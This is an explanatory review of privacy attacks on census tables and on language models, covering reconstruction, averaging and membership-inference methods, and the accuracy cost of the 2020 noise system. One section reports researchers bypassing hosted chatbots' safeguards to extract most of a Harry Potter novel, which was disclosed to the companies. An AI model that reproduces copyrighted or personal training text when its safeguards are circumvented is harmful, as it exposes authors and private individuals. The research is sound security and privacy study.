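Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the Bureau had used only one reconstruction, when a practically infinite number fit the published tables and each attaches different identities to the records. He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued this further in *Database reconstruction is not so easy and is different from reidentification* (2023).

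The number of possible reconstructions matters less than how much they differ. Suppose a thousand lists fit a block's tables, but all of them agree about Bob and disagree only about the race of two of his neighbours. An attacker then knows Bob's record for certain. The Bureau measured this disagreement and found none in blocks that hold 97 million people. When the team added two tables on race to an earlier version of the check, that number rose from 83 million to 97 million. The Bureau published many more tables that the team did not use, so the true number is probably higher.

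The check resolves the first half of the objection but not the second. The rebuilt records have no names, so identifying anyone still requires an accurate outside list of who lived where in April 2010.

### People unlike their neighbours

To separate leaks from guesses, Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstruction with two simple strategies. One always guesses the most common race and Hispanic origin on the block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's make-up. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, always guessing white is right for nine of the ten residents but wrong for the Asian resident. The majority guess therefore does best on average but always fails for people who differ from most of their neighbours, who are the people the tables are most likely to expose.

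The table gives the share of suspected matches for which each method got race and Hispanic origin right. Its last two rows cover people who differ from the majority on their block, are the only resident of their sex and age group, and live where only one reconstruction fits the published tables.

| Who was matched | Names from | Confirmed by the attack | Attack correct | Majority guess correct | Proportional guess correct |
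|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial files | 68 million | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Ideal data | 209 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Distinctive residents | Commercial files | 560,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Distinctive residents | Ideal data | 2.3 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the population as a whole. With commercial files, the majority guess beat the Bureau's elaborate attack, so the 52 million figure is very weak evidence that the tables leaked anything. The Bureau should have published this comparison in 2019, when it was arguing for a new system.

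The last two rows are good evidence of a leak. If someone is the only man in his late sixties on the block, the race that the tables show for that age and sex comes only from his record. If he had not answered the census, the attack would have found nobody to match him with. An outsider's guess about such people would be wrong four times out of five, while the attack was right 19 times out of 20.

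An outsider's success rate would be lower than the team's 95 percent, however. The team used confidential answers to pick out the people who differ from their neighbours and, when it used commercial files, counted only people whom those files placed on the correct block. An outsider could do neither. Some of the outsider's names would be out of date, and some of the records that looked distinctive would belong to households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere.

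The paper's abstract gives the number of exposed people as 3.4 million, which is the size of the whole group with ideal data. For about 28 percent of them, swapping had left nobody of the same sex and age group on the block, so the attack found no match. It correctly labelled 2.3 million, less than 1 percent of the US population. The number exposed could be higher, because the team left out most of the published tables and the blocks where more than one reconstruction fitted. About 24 million people who differ from the local majority live in blocks with fewer than 100 people, and the attack was right about such people there more than half the time.

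The team then ran the same attack on the 2010 data under other protections. Among the distinctive residents it matched, the attack was correct for 98 percent when the Bureau swapped 5 percent of households at random, without concentrating on small blocks, and for 76 percent when the Bureau swapped half of all households. With the noise system that the Bureau built for 2020, it was correct for 22 percent, about the same as the proportional guess.

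The two sides also disagree about whether the exposed facts matter. Ruggles and Van Riper say that the census asks only for basic characteristics, which are often available in voter registration or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race only as an example, and that a larger attack might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a family exceeding its lease's occupancy limit. These disclosures would be more serious, but the team did not try to rebuild households, so no experiment has shown how accurately an attacker could recover them.

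### Ranking the guesses

Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were correct. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) developed a way to identify those likely to be correct. Their program starts with a random list of people and adjusts it until its totals are close to the published ones. Because the start is random, each run ends with a slightly different list. They ran it many times and ranked the records by how often they appeared. If a 34-year-old Asian woman appears on a block in nearly every run, she is probably in the real data.

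This works because every run must match the same tables. If each run were a fair draw from all the populations that match the tables, the share of runs containing a record would equal the probability that the record is real. The program only approximates a fair draw, so the ranking shows which records to trust most, but it doesn't give a reliable probability for any of them.

Dick and colleagues had no access to the confidential answers, so for the census tests they used artificial records that the Bureau had released while developing its 2020 system, and treated those as the secret data. They compared their results with five baselines, each of which drew people at random from the population of one area, with areas ranging from the whole country to a single block. Starting from random lists, the program recovered more true records than every baseline except the block-level one. When it started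 from a baseline's own data, it beat that baseline as well. All of this ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card.

*An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023), from Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain, reports tests in which the ranking did not help an attacker name people or learn their characteristics. Both findings can be correct, because a record can be almost certain to exist and still be useless to an attacker. For example, knowing that a white woman in her thirties lives on a large, mostly white block does not single anyone out. Dick and colleagues acknowledge that attaching names is a separate problem, and cite earlier research to argue that the risk is generally high. Their experiment shows that an outsider can sort good reconstructed records from bad ones, but it does not measure how many of the good ones can be linked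 to a specific person.

Keller and Abowd argued in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, a reply published alongside the paper in *PNAS* in 2023, that an attacker can do damage without rebuilding a whole database. They compared the tables to software with a newly discovered security hole, which a responsible company repairs before anyone exploits it. Simson Garfinkel, who was on the team that attacked the 2010 tables, similarly argued that year that the older methods were no longer an option for 2020. The software comparison is only partly fair, because a patch usually has little downside for users, whereas noise makes the published figures less accurate for everybody. An agency therefore needs to know how likely an attack is before it can say how much protection is justified.

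### Averaging away the noise in Australia

An attack on TableBuilder, an online tool run by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, tested a different kind of protection. The tool lets people request custom census tables and adds a small random error to each count. *On the Connection Between the ABS Perturbation Methodology and Differential Privacy* explains that the agency chose the errors to create as much uncertainty as possible about each individual answer. The errors never exceed a fixed size, and the tool withholds very small counts.

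*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) showed how to remove the errors. An attacker can ask for a count in pieces, which works even if the tool always returns the same answer to the same question. The number of nurses in a town equals the number of male nurses plus the number of female nurses, and also the number born in Australia plus the number born elsewhere. Each pair of answers has different errors, so each sum is a new estimate of the same total.

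Suppose the error in each answer is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a single answer is often wrong. If the attacker finds 100 ways to split the total in two, and the errors are independent, the average of the 100 sums has a standard deviation of 0.2. Rounding this average to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 99 percent of the time. Keeping the maximum error secret does not help much. *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* is a plain-language account of the work. It describes another attack that showed why a privacy method should stay safe even when everyone knows how it works.

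TableBuilder had no privacy budget to limit how many such answers an attacker could collect. Asghar and Kaafar ran the attack on artificial data, using the same algorithm as TableBuilder. Asghar (2019) notes in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Perturbation Algorithms* that the attack would also work on the real Australian census, but that the two researchers did not run it there for ethical reasons.

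### What nobody has seen

None of these experiments shows that anyone has maliciously attacked a census. *Anonymization*, a review of the research, says that the Bureau's own attack is the only documented success of its kind against a fixed set of real published statistics. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, finds "not a single documented case" of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers. The Bureau has pointed out that a successful attacker might keep quiet. But the 2010 tables had been public for more than a decade when Keller and Abowd wrote that an attack was "only a matter of time", and they did not estimate when one would happen.

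Ruggles thinks that an investigator who tried this would soon find that most of the reconstructed records were wrong and give up. That prediction is reasonable if the investigator needs exact ages, but poor for an attacker who accepts age groups and concentrates on blocks where only one reconstruction fits. Even this attacker would be certain only about the contents of the swapped file, and would not know which households the Bureau had moved. Abowd accepted in his declaration that an outsider would need fieldwork, such as contacting a sample of the people, to find out how many matches were correct. The Bureau has since made this easier by publishing its own success rates. It has also released the code and public data needed to rebuild all 308.7 million records, though not the confidential answers that would confirm them.

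The experiments also provide little evidence about today's risk. The commercial files dated from around 2010, and Abowd and colleagues note that better files existed by 2020. An attacker could also be a government agency with its own accurate list of names and addresses.

The best-documented harms from US census data happened without anyone reconstructing records. Dick and colleagues point out that officials used the data to find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War, and that the Department of Homeland Security used special tabulations to track Arab Americans in 2002. Disclosure control aimed at individual records would have done little to prevent either, since both could be done with counts of an ethnic group in each neighbourhood.

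## Experiments that drew training text out of language models

The Census Bureau could check its attack against the confidential answers. Researchers who attack language models rarely have the full training data, so most of them take a text that they know or strongly suspect a developer used and test whether the model can reproduce it. They have recovered nearly complete novels this way. For most other text the results are much weaker, and they raise the same question as the census attack did about how much anyone could have got by guessing.

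### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to output passages of its training text, and early attacks of this kind recovered phone numbers and usernames. Carlini and others later turned the idea into a standard test. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage, then has the software pick the most likely next token until it has 50 more, about 38 words. If those 50 match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. AI companies use the same test in the reports they publish with new models, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025).

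The standard test misses a lot. In normal use the software picks each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and an early Llama model from Meta. The most likely continuation differs slightly from the book, so the standard test counts the passage as not extracted. When tokens are picked partly at random, the model outputs the exact passage about one time in seven, and it outputs the passage with at most five tokens changed at least 71 percent of the time.

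Software can calculate the chance of an exact copy without generating any text. It runs the real 50-token passage through the model once, records the probability of each token, and multiplies the probabilities together. If every token has a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5 percent. The usual threshold for calling a passage extractable is 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

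Near copies are harder to count, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with only two tokens replaced. Cooper and colleagues' program builds continuations token by token, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that end within five token changes of the original. Searching among the most probable continuations makes sense because a continuation with a total probability above 0.1 percent can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times in 50 tokens. The search may miss some near copies but never overstates their probability, so its results are minimums.

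They tried it on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The table shows what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages the largest version, with 32 billion weights, reproduced under each way of counting.

| | Exact copies only | Up to five tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Any continuation, if the total probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

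The standard test therefore found less than a quarter of what the broadest count found. The rates were close to zero on Wikipedia articles written after OLMo 2's training data ended.

Larger models reproduce more of their training text. The Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights had 240 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, compared with 535 for the 13-billion model and 4,324 for the 70-billion model. Many of the additional passages differ from the book only in details such as the spacing around a dash, perhaps because Meta's data contained several editions. *Gatsby* is famous, in the public domain and widely copied on the web, so the rise may be less steep for other texts.

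### Whole novels in open-weight models

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues examined the individual books behind low averages like these. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, reproduces only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3. Meta trained on this collection of nearly 200,000 books, which circulated on file-sharing networks. The researchers tested 200 of those books on 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and measured how much of the text fell inside at least one extractable target.

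For most books, the share memorized was under 2 percent, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The next table shows how much of two novels each of three models trained on Books3 reproduces with a probability of at least 10 percent per passage. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is suing Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
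|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 0.28% |
| Llama 1 65B | 15.0% | 0.13% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.10% | 0.32% |

A book's presence in the training data therefore predicts little by itself about how much of the book can be extracted. Popularity probably matters, since extracts from famous books appear on many websites. The developer's choices probably matter too. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49 percent of *The Alchemist* under the 0.1 percent threshold, compared with 4 to 6 percent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Longer prompts also extract more text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, many for their popularity, so the study can't show what share of all books a model has memorized.

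The researchers also tried to extract a whole book in one run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output until the end. The model produced all 304 pages of the Harry Potter novel except the chapter headings, which the researchers' program supplied. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Products with safeguards

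Hosted systems have filters and training meant to prevent such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these systems in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each system the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request and produced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, respectively. The longest near-exact passage, from Gemini, was 9,070 words. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8 percent of the novel. GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent, about 3,200 words, and stopped at the end of the first chapter.

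These results come from the most productive runs, and the team mostly chose books that were likely to work because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. Even so, most runs recovered 10 percent or less. "Plain request" slightly understates what the attack on Gemini required, because a copyright filter sometimes cut off the text until the researchers changed their settings. GPT-4.1's 4 percent reflects OpenAI's safeguards more than the model's memory, since the team got further text by starting at later chapters. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the four systems to have trained on it, and none could continue it.

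The team told the four companies in September and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December. The figures may not hold for the models that have replaced those tested.

### What a model could have guessed

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized a passage by deleting the passage from the training data and training the model again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to models built like GPT-2. The researchers found the training documents whose first 25 tokens led the model to complete the next 25 exactly, removed every exact copy of each 50-token passage, and retrained. The new model still completed about 40 percent of these passages.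 When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

Most of the surviving passages had near duplicates elsewhere in the data or followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the search on a small OLMo 2 model and finds that many of the completed texts are software licences and other boilerplate. Deleting one copy of a licence that appears thousands of times makes little difference.

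In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) estimate how much apparent extraction could be guessing, without retraining the model. They run the same test on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tested the largest OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written afterwards, each with a 50-token prompt. For 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages, and the estimated rate for unseen text was 1.84 percent, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

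This comparison catches errors in an earlier method, which treated a quotation as memorized if a prompt shorter than the quotation could produce it. That method counted the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take as memorized, but it also counted a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Meta had trained the model.

For single books, the researchers compared a book in Llama's training data with a newer one by the same author. They counted a passage as memorized if the model was more likely to produce it than any passage in the newer book. After they removed old quotations from the newer books, such as lines by Edgar Allan Poe in a *Hunger Games* prequel, this threshold was between one in 10²¹ and one in 10²⁷. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone who made 100,000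 attempts per passage could reliably get an exact copy of only 12.3 percent. At a thousand attempts per second, a passage with a probability of one in 10²¹ would take about seven times the age of the universe to appear. A model can therefore memorize much more of a text than anyone could extract by ordinary prompting. The method also requires a good match, which is impossible to find for the Sherlock Holmes stories because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead.

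### Comparing models with and without the text

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model predicts a document if that document was in its training data. It adapts Feldman's measure from the bird photos to text. For *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the accuracy of the models that had seen it with that of the models that had not.

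An American Jewish Congress announcement written all in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models trained without it. A formulaic report about stock options scored 0.04, because models that had never seen it had learned the formula from similar reports. Each model went through its data 60 times, far more than is usual for large collections, so the high scores overstate memorization in practice.

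Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a commercial model. *TRAP* (2026) shows that comparing only two models gives an estimate that is right on average if each document had an even chance of being in the training data, though any single estimate may be far off. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) avoid retraining in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* by checking whether an ending is likely only after its own opening or also after random openings from the training data. For example, "John Doe" is a likely ending for many sentences, so a model that puts it after "The murder was committed by" has not necessarily memorized anything.

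In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that earlier methods would classify as memorized are merely common by this test. That is hard to reconcile with the Wikipedia experiment, in which guessing explained almost none of the 50-token matches. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Tiwari and colleagues count a licence copied onto thousands of web pages as common, even if the model can reproduce it verbatim, whereas Cooper and colleagues count it as training text and would remove it from the comparison group. Someone worried about privacy can ignore the licence under either definition. The test also takes less computation than retraining but is only a rough substitute for it. In a check on 50 passages, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

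### Whether one document was in the data

Membership inference ought to be easier than extraction, because the tester only needs to learn whether a text was in the training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks they examined without using any model. In one popular benchmark, the task is to separate Wikipedia pages from before 2017, which the model had probably seen, from pages created after the start of 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best published attack picked out 43 percent of the older pages. Looking for dates in the text picked out 52 percent, and a program that learned which words were typical of each group picked out 95 percent. The apparent success of the published attacks may have come from detecting the age or style of a text rather than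 anything the model had stored.

Two later studies removed this flaw by randomly choosing which texts went into training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to learn how a model behaves with and without a given text in its training data. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a random training text above a random one left out of training, so guessing would score 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the attack never reached 0.7. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

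In the cleanest and most recent experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of training for a small OLMo 2 model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random into the training data. The Allen Institute had already published a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so the two models could be compared directly.

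Even with this ideal comparison, which no outsider would have, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of inserted documents that the model had seen once, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If one candidate in a hundred had been in the training data, about 96 percent of the test's positive results would be wrong. A refined test with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31 percent.

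Scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted into either model's training data also became more predictable, by nearly twice as much as insertion added, because the model had learned from the inserted papers what such papers are like. Alice's guess about Bob from the Montana figures works the same way. Without the matched pairs, an auditor could easily have mistaken this gain in predictability for a leak.

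Detection quickly gets easier with repetition. The test caught most papers that the model had seen between four and eight times, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection. Repetition also helps explain how a model can reproduce a novel when researchers struggle to detect a single document. The novel, or long extracts from it, probably appeared in the data many times, while the inserted documents appeared once. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily the attacker could detect it.

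### A passage compared with a census record

Many studies of language models did not estimate how often matches would occur by chance, the same omission that Ruggles and Van Riper criticized in the census attack. With that baseline, a long matching passage is much stronger evidence than a typical census match, because a model is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens of a novel. The 2025 book study looked at books published after Llama's training and found no passage of original prose to which the model assigned a probability of even one in a trillion. By contrast, guessing was right about one time in five even for the distinctive residents who provided the Census Bureau's best evidence.

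A news article or email extracted from a language model usually includes the names of the people it concerns, whereas a reconstructed census record has to be matched with an outside file to put a name to it.

In other respects the census attack is stronger evidence, because it started from only public tables. The standard test for language models prompts the model with half of a passage and checks its output against the other half. This proves that the model stores the text, but doesn't show that someone who didn't already have the text could learn anything new. The extraction of the whole Harry Potter novel from a few words is a rare exception.

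An attacker without the original text would also struggle to tell whether an extraction had succeeded. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote fluent scenes with the right characters and much of the right plot, but no passage was close enough to the book's text to count as extracted. Someone with the census tables, by contrast, can check whether only one set of records fits them.

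It can also be hard to tell where a passage came from. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model completed parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those parts were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which were presumably in its training data from other sources. In census data, by contrast, a unique record on a block can come only from one household's form.

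Finally, a failed extraction is weak evidence of safety, because another prompt might work, as the longer prompts for *Beloved* did.

### Phone numbers, emails and other personal details

Most of the recent experiments use books and Wikipedia because researchers know that developers trained on them. Those texts were already public, so the results are more relevant to copyright than to privacy. There is less evidence on personal data. Early attacks recovered phone numbers and usernames, and Cooper and colleagues tested models on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Exact copies made up a much larger share of what an attacker could extract from larger models than from smaller ones.

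The other experiments suggest that models usually memorize little of what appears only once in a huge collection, so a private person mentioned on one web page is probably safer than someone whose address appears on dozens. But personal records may be at greater risk than average text, because they often resemble the text with the highest counterfactual memorization, which was unusual text such as tables, lists and mixtures of languages.

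Short matches are usually weak evidence of memorization, but personal data can be an exception. A match is convincing when the text is hard to guess, and length is only a rough guide to that. A model may produce ten tokens of ordinary prose because they are predictable, but it is very unlikely to guess a correct ten-digit phone number that the prompt doesn't contain.

Individuals can do little to find out whether a model has memorized their data. Membership tests need the probability the model assigns to each token. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, but hosted services typically don't provide them. A person can ask a chatbot for their own phone number, but if it doesn't produce the number, that is almost no evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

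## Measured losses of accuracy when census tables and models are protected

The noise system the Census Bureau built for 2020 cut the success rate of the Bureau's own attack on distinctive residents from about 95 percent to 22 percent. It also made the published tables less accurate, and researchers have disputed since 2021 how much that matters. Developers who train a language model privately also trade accuracy for privacy. Google released such a model in 2025, so researchers can now measure that loss too.

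### Why the census errors are not purely random

The Bureau's program, TopDown, works in two stages. It first adds random noise to the counts at every level of geography, from the nation through states, counties, tracts and block groups down to blocks. The noise averages zero, but it makes some counts negative and leaves the levels inconsistent, so the counts for the blocks in a block group don't add up to the block group's own count. In the second stage, TopDown works down from the nation, choosing whole numbers at each level that are close to the noisy counts, are never negative, and add up to the figures already settled one level above, while keeping state populations exact.

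Suppose a block has 40 residents, all of them white, and TopDown has already fixed the total at 40. The noise changes the counts of white, Black, Asian and other residents from 40, 0, 0 and 0 to 38, 3, −3 and 2. These still add up to 40, but the Bureau can't publish a negative count. Raising the −3 to zero adds three people, so the program subtracts one from each of the other groups, leaving 37, 2, 0 and 1. The noise was as likely to be positive as negative, but after the adjustment any error overcounts the groups with no members and undercounts the group that makes up the whole block.

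Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, found that TopDown tends to add two or three people to small blocks, block groups and voting precincts, and to undercount large ones. They also compared two runs of the program on the 2010 census. If the errors were purely random, a town that gained people in the first run would be no more likely than any other to gain them in the second. But the errors in the adult populations of towns and cities had a correlation of 0.63 between the runs. Kenny and colleagues square this number and conclude that about 40 percent of the variation is systematic, which is probably too low. If each town's error is a fixed part plus a new random part, the correlation itself is the fixed part's share of the variation, which would be 63 percent.

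Census tracts showed almost no such pattern in their total populations, because TopDown adds noise directly to each tract's count and then keeps the adjusted count close to the noisy one. Towns, precincts, legislative districts and individual reservations don't fit TopDown's hierarchy, so their counts are sums of pieces. The Bureau has published the formula for the noise, but no simple formula describes the adjustment. A user who has only the final tables therefore can't calculate a margin of error for a given town.

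### Drawing electoral districts

Most states balance their congressional districts to within one person. For state legislative districts, courts normally accept a gap between the largest and smallest of up to 10 percent of the average population.

*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tested what would happen if mapmakers took the protected figures at face value. It compared the Bureau's trial runs of TopDown on the 2010 census with the official 2010 totals, which were an exact standard because swapping had left each block's total population unchanged. Software drew 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts, each within 0.1 percent of equal population according to trial data with an epsilon of 12.2. By the official totals, 9,915 of the maps broke that limit. Across 70 congressional districts in several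 states, the average population error was 308 people, but in two districts in and around Philadelphia it averaged 2,151.

The errors also systematically lowered the counts of precincts with a mix of white and non-white residents relative to precincts where nearly everyone was of one race. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the cause was the Bureau's accuracy target, which gave priority to the largest racial group in each area. Where mixed precincts are next to each other, these errors add up across a district instead of cancelling out.

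The Bureau then raised the total epsilon to 19.61 and changed the adjustment stage. When Kenny and colleagues repeated their tests, the largest error in any of the congressional districts had fallen from 2,164 people to 319, and the bias against mixed precincts had roughly halved. The finding of 9,915 failed maps therefore applies to a draft of the system. The later study of the two runs found that precincts and block groups between 30 and 70 percent non-white still lost people, but an average of only one to three each, out of a typical population of about 1,200.

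Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) reached more reassuring conclusions in *Census TopDown*. They ran an early version of the Bureau's program on reconstructed records for Texas and divided Dallas County into 175 districts of about 13,000 people each. With a total epsilon of 1 for all levels below the nation, far stricter than the final setting, compact districts had errors in the low hundreds of people, or 1 to 2 percent. In their runs, the adjustment moved neighbouring tracts' counts in the same direction, so compact districts had larger errors than districts assembled from scattered tracts.

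They then tested the evidence that lawyers use in voting-rights cases. To show that Hispanic residents favour different candidates from their neighbours, a lawyer plots each precinct's Hispanic share against a candidate's share of the vote and fits a line, which is steep if voting is divided. The noise made the line flatter, which would weaken a valid case, but nearly all of the change came from tiny precincts. Leaving those out, or weighting each precinct by its number of votes, almost removed the problem. In *Private Numbers in Public Policy*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) examined nine localities in Texas and Arizona and again found that the noise did not prevent balanced districts or hide divided voting.

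The largest test, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2024), covered 93 state legislative chambers. For each chamber, software drew 100,000 maps in which every district's population was within 5 percent of the average according to protected data from the final system. By the official totals, 41 percent of the maps for a typical chamber had at least one district outside that limit. When the software drew maps to a 4.5 percent limit instead, more than half of the chambers had no maps that broke the 5 percent limit. With a 4 percent limit, 90 percent of chambers had none.

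Mapmakers can allow for the noise by drawing districts to a tighter population limit than the law sets. This works because the noise is much smaller than the population differences they choose to allow. In Louisiana's state senate, the error from the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 percent, or about 90 people in a district of 116,000, so it can push a district over the legal limit only if the district was already close to it. Cianfarani and Cohen have shown that state legislatures can follow the equal-population rule with the protected data, which Kenny and colleagues had called impossible. A tighter limit cannot help a state that wants congressional districts equal to within one person, because there is no margin to tighten. Cohen and colleagues reply that no official rule demands such precision and that the census was never accurate enough to justify it.

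The number of majority-Black districts is more sensitive to the noise. A minority group that challenges a map under the Voting Rights Act usually has to show that it could be a majority of the adults in an additional district. Among ordinary simulated maps for Georgia's lower house, 9 percent had a different number of majority-Black districts in the official data than in the protected data, and the official number was almost always lower. When the software searched for maps with as many such districts as possible, as lawyers do, the share rose to 66 percent. Such a search probably selects districts just above 50 percent, including some that are above it only because of the noise.

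Kenny and colleagues found the opposite in a school district in New York State, where the protected data showed too few voting districts with a Black and Hispanic majority. They inferred each voter's race from surname and neighbourhood, and the noise affected those inferences. A lawyer would need to know which method an expert used before guessing the direction of the error.

### Which errors to compare with

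Cohen and colleagues objected that the 2021 study treated the published 2010 figures as the truth and so "ignores the effects of swapping" and other errors that courts have known about for years. Kenny and his co-authors rejected the objection in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*. The objection does not apply to total populations, which swapping did not change, but it does matter for counts by race, because swapping had altered those in the 2010 tables too.

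Kenny and colleagues could later separate the two kinds of error because, in April 2023, the Bureau published the noisy counts for 2010 from before the adjustment. The noise in these counts averages zero, so subtracting them from another version of the tables and averaging the differences over thousands of places cancels the noise and leaves that version's average error. This method works for both swapping and TopDown and doesn't require access to anyone's confidential answers. The next table gives the average size of the errors in a block's total population, using the Bureau's estimates for the errors unrelated to privacy. The median populated block had 23 residents.

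| Source of error | Average error in a block's population |
|---|---|
| Noise before adjustment | 39.1 people |
| TopDown after adjustment | 4.9 people |
| People missed or counted wrongly | 5.5 people |
| Other mistakes, such as a home in the wrong location | 1.5 people |
| Swapping | 0 |

The adjustment that introduces the bias thus also removes most of the noise. Defenders of TopDown can note from this table that its error is slightly smaller than the error from miscounting, and the Supreme Court has long let states draw districts from census counts it knows to be imperfect. But the privacy error adds to the miscounting, as critics can point out, and raises the variance of block populations by about 75 percent.

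For counts by race, TopDown and swapping were about equally accurate, with a typical error of about three people per block. The Bureau's own attack was far less successful against TopDown than against the 2010 tables, so TopDown protected these counts better at a similar accuracy. However, it did not keep block totals exact, as swapping had. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) shows that a kind of swapping similar to the 2010 method also satisfies a version of differential privacy. The paper cautions against simply comparing the two privacy budgets, because each method leaves different totals unprotected.

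In large areas, counting errors matter much more than the noise added for privacy. The 2020 census missed an estimated 4.99 percent of Hispanic residents and 3.30 percent of Black residents, and overcounted white residents by 0.66 percent. In a district with 100,000 Hispanic residents, that would mean about 5,000 missing people, a much bigger problem for a mapmaker than a privacy error of 319 people in a congressional district. But the Bureau tries to prevent miscounts, whereas it chooses how much noise to add, so the size of the miscounts doesn't settle whether the noise is worthwhile.

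### Small places and tribal lands

The comparison is less favourable to the Bureau in small places. Errors from miscounting grow with population, from an average of 0.4 people in blocks with one to nine residents to 14.5 in blocks with more than a thousand. Privacy errors stay roughly the same size, so they are likely to be the main source of error in a block of six people. The typical error in the count of a small racial group there can exceed the group's actual size. By Cianfarani and Cohen's figures, the average error is about 25 percent in urban blocks but only 0.31 percent in counties with fewer than 1,000 people. A rural county's head count is therefore safe to use, but a count for one neighbourhood within it may not be.

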